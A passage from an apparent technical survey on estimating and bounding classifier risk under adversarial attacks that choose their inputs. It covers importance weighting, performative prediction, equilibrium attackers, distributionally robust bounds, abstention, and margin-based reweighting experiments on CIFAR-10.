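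Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies for missing data. A company can forbid the items that the old rule never chose, predict the missing rewards with a model, or consider only new rules that seldom choose such items. For an engineer estimating risk, forbidding items corresponds to limiting the claim to the kinds of attacks seen in training. Predicting the missing losses replaces the old bias with the average prediction error. Restricting the rules worked particularly well in their experiments, but a defender can't do the same because the attacker chooses the attacks.

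Tanaka and colleagues work around deterministic logs by using the randomness of users' clicks. Two different rankings can lead to a click on the same item, so the clicks overlap even when the rankings do not. There is no obvious equivalent for attacks on classifiers, because the classifier responds to the altered input as a whole.

An engineer can create some overlap by selecting each training attack at random from several methods with recorded probabilities. If training uses pixel changes 90% of the time and rotations 10%, and real attackers use the same rotations 60% of the time, each rotated example gets a weight of 6. There is still no weight for a method nobody thought to include.

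### How much the weights can correct, and at what cost

In the worked example, the training attack's error rate on fresh inputs was 0.08 for safe and 0.78 for fragile ones, or 0.22 on average. With the skilled attacker's targeting weights of 0.375 and 3.5, the average becomes

$$0.8\times0.375\times0.08+0.2\times3.5\times0.78=0.57$$

The estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.57 without any new attacks. The true risk was 0.58, and the remaining difference of 0.01 comes from the real attacker's technique, which targeting weights cannot correct for.

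These weights require knowing that the attacker aims 70% of attacks at fragile inputs, and the estimate is sensitive to that share:

| Assumed share aimed at fragile inputs | Weight, safe | Weight, fragile | Estimate | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no selection) | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 64% |
| 70% (correct) | 0.375 | 3.5 | 0.57 | 39% |
| 90% | 0.125 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 25% |

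Each percentage point of error in the assumed share moves the estimate by 0.7 points. An engineer who guessed 50% would report 0.43. But if the engineer could classify 100 randomly chosen real attacks as aimed at safe or fragile inputs, the observed share would have a standard error of 4.6 points, which adds only 3.2 points of uncertainty to the estimate.

The last column of the table gives the effective sample size as a share of the actual one. It is the number of examples drawn directly from the target distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation for N weighted examples is

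$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{Var}(r)}=\frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$$

where the second form holds because the weights average to 1. With the correct weights, E[r²] is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.56, so 1,000 weighted examples are worth about 390. The wrong guess of 50% gives a larger effective sample, which makes the worse estimate look more precise.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the derivation of this formula and find several rough approximations in it. The formula applies to normalised weights and ignores the loss. In this example, an exact large-sample calculation gives 43% for normalised weights, close to the formula's 39%, but only 15% for plain weights. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points for normalised weights and 4.0 for plain weights. Plain weighting is noisier because the number of fragile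 examples in a sample varies by chance and each one counts 3.5 times.

The formula uses only the weights, so it also can't detect a failure of overlap. If attackers don't select which inputs to attack but use an entirely new technique, every targeting weight is 1, and the effective sample is the full 1,000 even though none of those examples resembles a real attack.

Real inputs rarely fall into two distinct groups. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that the density ratio is unknown in practice and must be estimated from data. *Stratified Learning* notes that the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input features, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Grouping inputs by a single score, such as how close the model is to an error, would make the problem manageable, but only if attackers choose inputs by a similar criterion.

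*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise that makes the weights less extreme by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. In the example, taking the square roots of the weights and normalising them raises the effective sample size to 75%, but also lowers the estimate to 0.38.

Normalising has a cost of its own. An engineer often knows the weights only up to a constant factor, and then has to divide the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, point out that this makes the estimate a ratio of two random quantities and therefore biased, even when overlap holds and plain weighting would be unbiased. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, prove that for large N the bias is approximately

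$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^2(\ell-R)\big]$$

where R is the true weighted risk, here 0.57. In the example this comes to −0.46/N, or about a third of a percentage point for a batch of 128.

The bias is larger in small batches. With a single example, the weight cancels and the average estimate is back at 0.22. With batches of ten, it is 0.51. About one in nine of these ten-example batches contains no fragile inputs, so no weighting can account for the loss on them. Batches with many fragile inputs do not make up for this, because dividing by the sum of the weights limits how far they can raise the estimate.

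Averaging many batches reduces the noise but not this bias, which depends on the size of each batch. Normalising once over a large test set makes the bias negligible. It may matter more in training, where every step uses a new small batch. Deligiannidis and colleagues cite research on stochastic gradients in which bias of this kind sometimes left a lasting error and sometimes had no significant effect, depending on how large the bias was.

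### Attackers who react to the model

The weights above assume a fixed Q, but Q changes with the model when attackers adapt. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of predictions that change the data they are meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory replaces the fixed distribution with a map from each model to the distribution that results from deploying it.

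For attacks, write Q(θ) for the distribution that a model with weights θ will face, and z for an attacked input with its label. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

The performative risk PR is a model's loss on the attacks that it will face. The decoupled risk DPR is the loss of a model θ′ on the attacks that another model θ faces. An operator who tests a new model on attacks logged against the old one estimates the decoupled risk rather than the performative risk, even if the logs are complete and correctly labelled.

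Suppose the operator of the example classifier retrains it, and the new version errs on 20% of attacked fragile inputs but on 35% of attacked safe ones. In last year's logs, 70% of attacks were on fragile inputs, so the error rate estimated from them is 24.5%. If attackers notice the change and aim 70% of their attacks at the inputs that used to be safe, the rate will be 30.5%.

Old logs would still be a fair guide after a small update if attackers reacted smoothly. Perdomo and colleagues call a map ε-sensitive if the distance between Q(θ) and Q(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between the weights. (They measure the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.) If the loss also changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then

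$$|\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')|\le L\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Neither assumption fits attacks well. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite L. A small patch that blocks one technique may make attackers drop that technique entirely.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map is fixed, though the decision-maker doesn't know it, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This is doubtful for attackers because they learn and share tools, and an unchanged model may face different attacks in its second year.

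Much of the research on performative prediction looks for stable models. A stable model is the best one for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the map is not too sensitive and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which is not generally true for neural networks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the restriction on the map for a broad class of online learning algorithms. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) seeks stability with few deployments, because deploying a model often costs far more than collecting data.

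These results describe where retraining leads, but they don't let an operator calculate a model's risk in advance. The operator has to deploy the model and observe the attacks unless they already know how attackers will react to it. For example, if all attackers run the same public tool against the finished model, on inputs in their natural proportions, the operator can run that tool on fresh examples and average the loss.

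### Assuming that the attacker plays an equilibrium

Game theory is another way to predict the attacker's reaction. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If attackers play their equilibrium strategy, an engineer can in principle calculate Q from the rules of the game, without data on attackers.

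*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with points on a line. Half of the points lie at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier answers +1 only for points below −1/2, and the right classifier answers +1 only for points above 1/2. Before any attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the points wrong. The attacker may move each point by up to 1.

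Against either classifier alone, the attacker can cause an error on every point. Against the right classifier, for example, the attacker moves the points at 0 to 1 and the points at 1 to 0, and the classifier already gets the points at −1 wrong. The defender does better by tossing a coin for each input to decide which classifier to use. The defender then misclassifies points that start at 0 only half the time, whichever way the attacker moves them, and the error rate falls to 3/4.

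If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, a defender who knows this can use the left classifier and cut the error rate to 1/2. The attacker can prevent that by also tossing a coin. The error rate is then 3/4 again, and neither side can improve on it alone.

Meunier and colleagues prove that this balance holds beyond the example. For bounded losses, under mild technical conditions, the lowest worst-case risk a randomised classifier can approach equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. Seeing the classifier therefore gives an attacker no advantage over a defender at equilibrium. The common value is the risk under an equilibrium attacker, and it caps the risk from any other attacker under the same rules.

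As an estimate of R_Q, though, this value can be too high or too low. In the example, an attacker who leaves every point alone causes an error rate of 1/4, so the equilibrium value of 3/4 is far too high for unskilled attackers. It is too low for attackers who choose which points to send, because the rules only let the attacker move points. An attacker who sent only points labelled +1 and moved them to 0 would fool the coin-tossing defender every time.

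The assumption also requires the defender to play the equilibrium, which in the example means randomising. A defender who deploys either classifier alone faces a worst-case error rate of 1, so the value of 3/4 does not apply. An equilibrium is also hard to calculate. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst attack is usually NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and their first algorithm assumes access to an approximate solution.

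Ordinary adversarial training does not necessarily find an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) treats it as a game in which the attacker and the model take turns playing their best response to each other. This process may fail to converge even in a simple game with linear classifiers. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that earlier theoretical analyses of the equilibrium in adversarial training covered only toy models and players that do not change over time.

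The example with points on a line shows how the process can cycle. If the defender uses the left classifier, the attacker moves the points at 0 to the left. The defender switches to the right classifier, the attacker moves those points to the right, and the defender switches back. The defender's error rate is 1/2 or less just after each switch and 1 after the attacker responds. A training log would alternate between these error rates and never show the equilibrium value of 3/4.

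## Bounds that hold without knowing the attack distribution

An unbiased estimate of the risk under attack requires enough data or assumptions to single out one attack distribution Q. A bound requires less. It is a number U that the defender can compute and that R_Q stays below, with high probability, for every Q in some set 𝒬:

$$\Pr(R_Q\le U)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every }Q\in\mathcal{Q}$$

The defender only has to be right that the set contains the real Q, but U has to be high enough for the worst member of the set. In the worked example, a bound of 0.58 holds for both the skilled and the crude attacker, but it is nine times the crude attacker's true risk.

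A useful bound cannot cover every attack distribution. If attackers can send even one input that the model gets wrong, they can send it every time, which makes R_Q equal to 1. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that the bound covers the real attackers.

### Comparing future attacks with training attacks

One way to limit the set of future attacks is to require them to resemble the training attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound under this kind of requirement. Its method trains a model partly on attacks generated against other models with fixed weights, because a network that trains against a simple one-step attack on itself can learn to weaken the attack without becoming robust. Attacks on fixed models don't weaken in this way, and they come from distributions A₁, …, A_k that stay the same throughout training.

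The theorem covers a model trained on N such attacks, with equal numbers from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the class F satisfies

$$|\hat L-R_Q|\;\le\;\mathrm{disc}(A,Q)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_N(F)+O\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}\Big)$$

The last two terms allow for the finite training sample. Rad_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models in the class can fit random labels, and it goes to zero as N grows. The first term is the discrepancy between the training attacks and Q:

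$$\mathrm{disc}(A,Q)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\sup_{f,f'\in F}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}[f(x')=f'(x')]-\Pr_{Q}[f(x')=f'(x')]\Big|$$

The discrepancy is the difference between how often two models agree on the training attacks and how often they agree on future ones, for the pair of models that makes this difference largest. Suppose training covers small pixel changes and blurring, and two models agree on 95% of the pixel-changed images and 90% of the blurred ones. If future attackers use rotations and the models agree on 60% of the rotated images, the discrepancy is at least (0.35 + 0.30)/2 = 0.325. The bound then allows the risk to exceed the training loss by at least 32.5 percentage points, even with unlimited training data.

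The bound is useful only if the discrepancy is small, and a defender can't check that before the attacks arrive. Afterwards, the defender could estimate the discrepancy without labelling the attacks, since its definition only compares models with each other. The defender would have to search over all pairs of models, and any one pair gives only a lower limit on the discrepancy. Even a small discrepancy controls the error rate only if some model in the class labels the attacked inputs correctly.

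For large networks, the bound is probably vacuous. A class flexible enough to tell rotated images from pixel-changed ones very likely contains two models that agree on all the pixel changes and disagree on all the rotations. The discrepancy is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate. The theorem is more useful for choosing training attacks. Future attacks need not stay within the limit ε on pixel changes, and Tramèr and colleagues explain that the discrepancy tends to be small when models rank in much the same order of robustness under future attacks as under the training attacks.

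Dai and colleagues bound only the threat-model gap, R_T − R_S, and they do it through a property of the model. They split a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier that turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of the features is the distance between the two permitted versions of an input whose features lie furthest apart, averaged over inputs:

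$$V(\varphi,T)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|\varphi(x_1)-\varphi(x_2)\|$$

Suppose that the top classifier's output changes by at most b per unit of change in the features, and the loss by at most a per unit of change in the output. If T contains S, then

$$R_T-R_S\le a\,b\,V(\varphi,T)$$

The bound holds because the worst change in S and the worst change in T both lie in T(x). Their features therefore differ by at most the maximum distance, and their losses by at most ab times that distance.

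A defender who doesn't know T can't compute V(φ, T), so Dai and colleagues introduce an expansion function s, an increasing function with s(0) = 0 that satisfies V(φ, T) ≤ s(V(φ, S)) for every feature extractor in the class. If one exists, lowering the variation over the known set S also lowers the bound for T. The defender can estimate V(φ, S), although a gradient search may miss the furthest pair and return too low a value. Whether s exists depends on T, so a defender who doesn't know T can't check whether the bound holds.

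In ordinary training S(x) contains only x, so V(φ, S) is always zero and generally no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear features that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others, when S limits the size of a change under one norm and T adds changes limited under another. In the simplest case, doubling ε doubles the variation. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation in 315 saved versions of a standard image network for each of two training threat models. In all four comparisons, a line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. These comparisons involved only size-limited pixel changes, so they are weak evidence about rotations or more unusual changes.

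Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound can be loose. Cross-entropy changes by at most √2 per unit of change in a network's raw output scores. If those scores can move by 3 units on an average input, the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 4.2, while a model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of only 2.3.

### Bounds from the training set alone

For simpler models, a defender can bound the worst-case risk without held-out data. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for support vector regression, which predicts a number by drawing a band around a line or curve. Training favors a narrow band but penalizes each example outside it. The model errs when the true value falls outside the band.

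The defender specifies a region of altered versions around each example, and the model fails on that example if any part of the region lies outside the band. To make the band more robust, the defender can also train on a few altered copies of each example. The bound depends on a count that Campi and colleagues name the adversarial complexity. It is the number s of training examples that meet at least one of two conditions:

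- part of the example's region lies outside the band
- one of its training copies lies exactly on the band's edge

The first condition gives the training error under the assessed attacks. The second measures how closely the band has fitted itself to the sample, because the points on the edge hold it in place. With confidence 1 − β,

$$\underline{\varepsilon}(s)\le R_T\le\overline{\varepsilon}(s)$$

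where the two limits depend only on s, β and the number of examples N, and both approach s/N as N grows. Here T is the region that the defender chose to assess, and it can differ from the alterations in the training copies. If some copies lie outside the region, a training example also counts towards s when one of its copies falls outside the band. Only the upper limit then holds.

Campi and colleagues tried this on 500 synthetic examples with β = 0.0001:

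| Altered copies in training | Relative width of band | Examples whose region leaves the band | Complexity | Bounds on worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 24 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| On the edge of the region | 1.13 | 7 | 7 | 0 to 5.5% |
| 1.5 times as far out | 1.22 | 0 | 4 | at most 4.4% |

The third model has zero training error under the assessed attacks, but the theorem's upper bound on its risk is 4.4%. That margin covers the fitting error that the training loss does not reflect.

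The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that, for a given input, the outputs are not concentrated on single values. A defender can usually judge whether both assumptions hold. The choice of region is harder to justify, because the bound does not cover attacks outside it. The defender can at least keep the model fixed, enlarge the region step by step, and see at what attack strength the bound becomes unacceptable.

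Campi and colleagues tested the bounds on NASA data from flights in which a small remotely piloted aircraft stalled. They trained on 1,350 points from twelve flights and chose a region that reflected how much points typically vary between flights. The bounds on the worst-case risk were 4.8% to 12% for an ordinary model and 0.2% to 2.9% for one trained on altered copies, whose band was 18% wider. On four other flights, the ordinary model mispredicted 1.92% of the points and the other model 0.34%. To approximate a worst case over the four flights, they multiplied these rates by four, which gave 7.6% and 1.4%, both within the bounds. They concede that the multiplication is crude, and the test did not include a deliberate attack.

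The theory extends to other methods that minimise a convex function with penalties for violated constraints, including some classifiers. Neural networks fall outside it because their training problem is not convex. The theory also takes examples in their natural proportions, so it does not cover targeting. A simple correction is available if no attacker picks any example more than w_max times as often as it naturally occurs. For error counts,

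$$R_Q\le\mathbb{E}_D[w\,M_T]\le w_{\max}\,R_T$$

With w_max = 3.5, the upper limit of 2.9% for the robust flight model becomes about 10%.

### The worst distribution within a set distance

Capping the weights is a case of distributionally robust optimisation. This method starts from a distribution P that the defender can sample, draws a set of distributions around it, and takes the largest expected loss over the whole set:

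$$\sup_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

A defender can use this value as a bound or train a model to minimise it. The distance d determines which attackers the set contains, and the radius ρ limits how far they can depart from P.

A common choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of ln(q/p). Its unit is the nat. The largest expected loss then has a formula that needs only averages under P:

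$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

This is the dual formula. It replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, λ. To see that the right side is a valid bound, rewrite the average under P as one under Q and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm:

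$$\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\ge\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\frac pq\,e^{\ell/\lambda}\Big]\ge\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\lambda}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives the bound for every Q within the radius. The best λ makes the bound exact, except in limiting cases where λ can only approach the value that would make it exact.

For the example classifier, let P be the natural mix of inputs with the worst change in S applied to each. The error rate under P is 0.26, and the formula gives:

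| Radius ρ (nats) | Largest error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 1.35 or more | 1 |

The skilled attacker's mix of inputs has an error rate of 0.66 under S, and a radius below 0.35 nats would give a bound lower than that. The attacker's distribution is further out, at 0.7 ln 3.5 + 0.3 ln 0.375 = 0.58 nats, because it puts extra weight on a whole group of inputs, including fragile ones that don't fail. The worst distribution in the formula puts its extra weight only on inputs that fail. A guarantee that covers this attacker therefore needs a radius of 0.58 nats, which gives a bound of 0.78. Capping the weights at 3.5 instead would give a bound of 0.91.

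The defender cannot determine which radius to use from the training data. Logs of real attacks help somewhat, but sorting them into safe and fragile gives only a lower bound on the divergence, because attackers may also be selective within each group.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that training with the formula can return the same classifier as ordinary training. When the loss counts errors, the largest error rate within a given radius depends only on the error rate under P and rises with it until it reaches 1, so a classifier that minimises the error rate under P also minimises the largest error rate.

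Suppose a second model errs on 20% of safe inputs and 60% of fragile ones under the worst change in S. Its error rate is 0.28 on the natural mix and 0.48 on the skilled attacker's mix, where the first model's is 0.66. The first model still scores better on the robust objective at every radius below 1.27 nats, because its error rate on the natural mix is only 0.26.

Smooth training losses do not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that if P is fully known and the model can take any form, the robust objective has a solution that is also the best ordinary classifier for P. With finite data and two classes, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which gives outliers more influence.

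The objection applies to training, but the bound remains valid for any fixed model. Hu and colleagues address the objection by assuming more about how the distribution can shift. In the example, a defender could assume that attackers can change the shares of safe and fragile inputs but can't choose particular inputs within each group. A radius of 0.58 then gives exactly 0.66 for the first model and 0.48 for the second, so training would select the second. However, the defender has to know the relevant groups.

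The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also infinite whenever Q contains an attack that P never produces, so no finite radius covers a new technique. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn P into Q. Its strictest version, of order infinity, is the farthest that any of the probability has to move.

That version leads back to the worst-case risk. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, take P to be the clean data and let S(x) contain all changes of size at most ε. They prove that

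$$R_S=\sup_{Q\in\Gamma_\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

where Γ_ε contains every distribution that keeps the natural share of each label and moves the inputs with that label by at most ε. The theorem requires bounded inputs and a continuous model and loss. If a measurable rule also picks a worst change for each example, R_S equals the risk under a single distribution, the one that results from applying the rule to clean data. A defender can check continuity, which holds for standard networks with smooth losses but not for error counts. Liu and colleagues cite similar results by others for classification.

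R_S is therefore the risk under attack for one particular attacker, who takes inputs in their natural proportions and always finds the worst change. The skilled attacker's distribution is not in Γ_ε, because raising the share of fragile inputs from 20% to 70% means moving half the probability from safe inputs to fragile ones, usually over a distance much greater than ε.

A bound on a Wasserstein distance of finite order limits an average of the changes over all inputs, so an attacker can change some inputs less and others more. Bai, He and colleagues point out in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that this makes the attacker strictly stronger than one with the same limit on each input. Suppose half of the inputs need a change of 0.05 to cause an error and half need 0.15. If every change must be at most 0.1, the error rate is 50%. If only the average must be at most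 0.1, the attacker can fool the model on every input.

Here, too, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, give it for order p, writing z for an example and its label:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\gamma\,d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

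The number γ sets a penalty on distance, and the attacker changes an input only if the extra loss exceeds the penalty. For linear regression with squared error and p = 2, Mehrabi and colleagues reduce the formula to (√R + ε‖θ‖)², where R is the ordinary risk. A model with R = 1 and weights of length 2 has a worst-case risk of 1.44 at ε = 0.1. For neural networks, the inner maximum is as hard to find as in adversarial training. Bai and colleagues consider direct training on the Wasserstein objective computationally infeasible, and they approximate the objective for small ε using the average size of the loss gradient.

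### Querying the attacker

A defender who doesn't know the threat model may still be able to test models against an attacker. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, begin with a perfect attacker. Given a model and a labelled example, this attacker either confirms that no permitted change causes an error or returns one that does. The simplest algorithm goes through the training examples, adds each successful attack to the data, updates the model, and repeats until the attacker finds no successful attack on any example.

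The guarantee depends on the Littlestone dimension of the model class, written d_L. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the right answer after each guess and some model in the class is always right. If some model in the class withstands every permitted change, then with probability 1 − δ the algorithm achieves a worst-case risk of at most ε from

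$$m=O\Big(\frac{d_L+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

training examples, with at most about d_L queries for each.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that some queries to the attacker are unavoidable, even with unlimited clean data. In their proof, the learner knows the data distribution completely, but only the attacker's answers show which of many possible threat models applies.

A perfect attacker is usually impossible to build, and the defender can't verify that some model in the class is fully robust. With an imperfect attacker, such as PGD, a similar number of examples and queries ensures a low error rate against future attacks by that same attacker, provided it does not learn or adapt. A defender can check that a fixed public tool meets this condition, but can't check it for human attackers.

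If the defender can see every attack and update the model after each success, the best learner limits the total number of successful attacks to at most d_L, however the attacker adapts. For example, suppose one of a million candidate models is never fooled, and the defender always answers with the majority vote of the models that have made no mistakes so far. Each successful attack eliminates at least half of the remaining models, so at most 19 attacks can succeed.

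That limit is on the number of successes, not their rate. Nineteen successes would be 0.19% of 10,000 attempts but 95% of 20. For the limit to hold, the defender also has to notice each success and learn the correct label before the next attack. Some simple classes of model have no limit. If the model is a cut-off on a continuous scale, an attacker can keep choosing points between the values the defender has already seen.

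### Seeing the inputs and declining to answer

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows attackers to study the trained classifier and then send any inputs, in any proportions. But the defender sees the whole batch of unlabeled inputs before answering, and may decline to answer some of them.

The defender needs both advantages. A classifier that could not abstain would have to label even inputs unlike anything in the training data. The defender must see the batch to detect an attacker who has found one misclassified input and sent it a thousand times, since each copy may look normal on its own.

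The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches the model class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. Rejectron abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, because the training data cannot be used to determine which is right. It repeats the search until no remaining classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch.

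For n training examples and a batch of n inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every batch that the attacker could construct. Wrong answers make up at most a share ε* of the batch, and Rejectron declines at most a share ε* of the original inputs from which the attacker started, where

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model class can label in every possible way. It is 10 for a linear classifier with nine features. With δ = 0.01, ε* is 17% for n = 10,000 and 6% for n = 100,000. A neural network's VC dimension can be in the millions, so the bound requires impractically large samples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and rejections together must be at least of order √(d/n) for some model classes, so better analysis can't improve the bound much.

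An attacker who can't cause many errors can still cause rejections. The rejected share of the batch can be as high as ε* plus the share of inputs the attacker changed, so an attacker who changes every input may get the whole batch rejected. A content-moderation service could send the rejected images to human reviewers, but a system that has to act immediately may not have that option.

The guarantee assumes that the correct labelling belongs to the model class and stays the same between training and use. A defender can measure the rejection rate on held-out data but cannot confirm that the class contains the correct labelling. If the best model in the class still mislabels a fraction η of inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can in general keep the combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is about 10%.

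## Experiments on attackers who choose which inputs to attack

In principle, reweighting can correct the training loss for the attacker's choice of inputs. Zeng and colleagues tried this without data on attackers. They assumed that attackers prefer inputs on which the model is unsure or wrong, and gave those inputs more weight in training. They then tested the resulting image classifiers against a simulated attacker with the same preference.

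### Weights based on the margin

The weights depend on the margin m, which is the probability the model gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to a wrong one. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the answer is wrong. For each attacked training image, the algorithm multiplies the loss by

$$s=e^{-\alpha m}$$

With α = 2, an image the model gets right with a margin of 0.8 has a weight of 0.20, and one it gets wrong with a margin of −0.8 has a weight of 4.95. The search for attacks also uses the weight, because it maximises the weighted loss.

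Zeng and colleagues interpret s as their density ratio, which compares the probabilities of two different points, the altered image and the original. A proper importance weight compares two distributions at the same point. The interpretation works only if attackers alter images exactly as the training attack does and no two images have the same altered version. Each altered image then corresponds to one original, and the ratio of their probabilities is the targeting weight w. With continuous densities, the ratio also needs a correction for how much the attack stretches the space around each image.

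A density ratio must also average 1 over the data, but s does not have to. If every image had a margin of 0.5 and α were 2, every weight would be 0.37, and the weighted loss would be 37% of the ordinary loss even though all images counted equally. Zeng and colleagues do not normalise the weights in training. They correctly prove that a small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the weighted loss over all the data, but that loss equals the risk under attack only if the weights are right.

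The method uses an α chosen by hand, without data on attacks, so in effect it trains on a steeper loss function that penalises confident errors more.

### How selection lowers accuracy

The experiments applied the weights to ordinary adversarial training and to a popular variant called TRADES. As Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, set it out, TRADES minimises

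$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image x. The penalty measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change between x and the attacked version x′, and the attack searches for the x′ that changes them most. A larger 1/λ puts more emphasis on robustness.

On CIFAR-10, the simulated attacker ran 20 steps of PGD on every test image and then chose images with probability proportional to s. These were the robust accuracies in per cent:

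| Attacker's α | TRADES | TRADES, weighted | Ordinary adversarial training | Ordinary, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 53.38 | 54.10 | 49.29 | 49.53 |
| 1 | 33.36 | 36.36 | 25.09 | 26.49 |
| 1.5 | 25.92 | 29.52 | 17.33 | 18.92 |
| 2 | 19.78 | 23.62 | 11.66 | 13.19 |

The weighted TRADES model used α = 2 in training. For the weighted version of ordinary training, the main results also give α = 2, but an appendix lists the same numbers under α = 0.1.

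The published formula for these accuracies adds up the normalised weights of the correctly classified images and then mistakenly divides by the number of test images. Normalised weights sum to 1, so with 10,000 test images the result could never exceed 0.01%. The reported figures are far higher, so the calculation evidently left out the division.

Letting the attacker choose which inputs to attack lowers the TRADES model's accuracy by 33.6 percentage points at α = 2, and weighted training recovers 3.8 of those points. Weighted training helps more on handwritten digits, where it raises accuracy from 52.15% to 66.71%, and less on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in more classes, where it raises accuracy from 15.33% to 17.79%.

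The size of the drop depends on α, and Zeng and colleagues offer no evidence about which α describes real attackers. Misclassified images have negative margins, so an attacker with any positive α favours them, and as α grows the attacker concentrates on the image with the lowest margin. Accuracy can therefore take any value from 53.38% down to zero.

However, a much simpler attacker, with less information than the simulated one, does about as much damage. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an average robust accuracy of 49% but only 14% on its weakest class. Someone who attacked only images of that class would succeed 86% of the time without knowing any margins, which is close to the simulated result for ordinary adversarial training at α = 2.

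### How much of the gain is real

The test attacker picks images by the same formula that set the training weights, so the test is favourable to the method. It also has a flaw that makes the gain hard to interpret. Let a be the accuracy under uniform attack, and let k be the average weight of a misclassified image divided by the average weight of a correctly classified one. The accuracy against the selective attacker is then

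$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)\,k}$$

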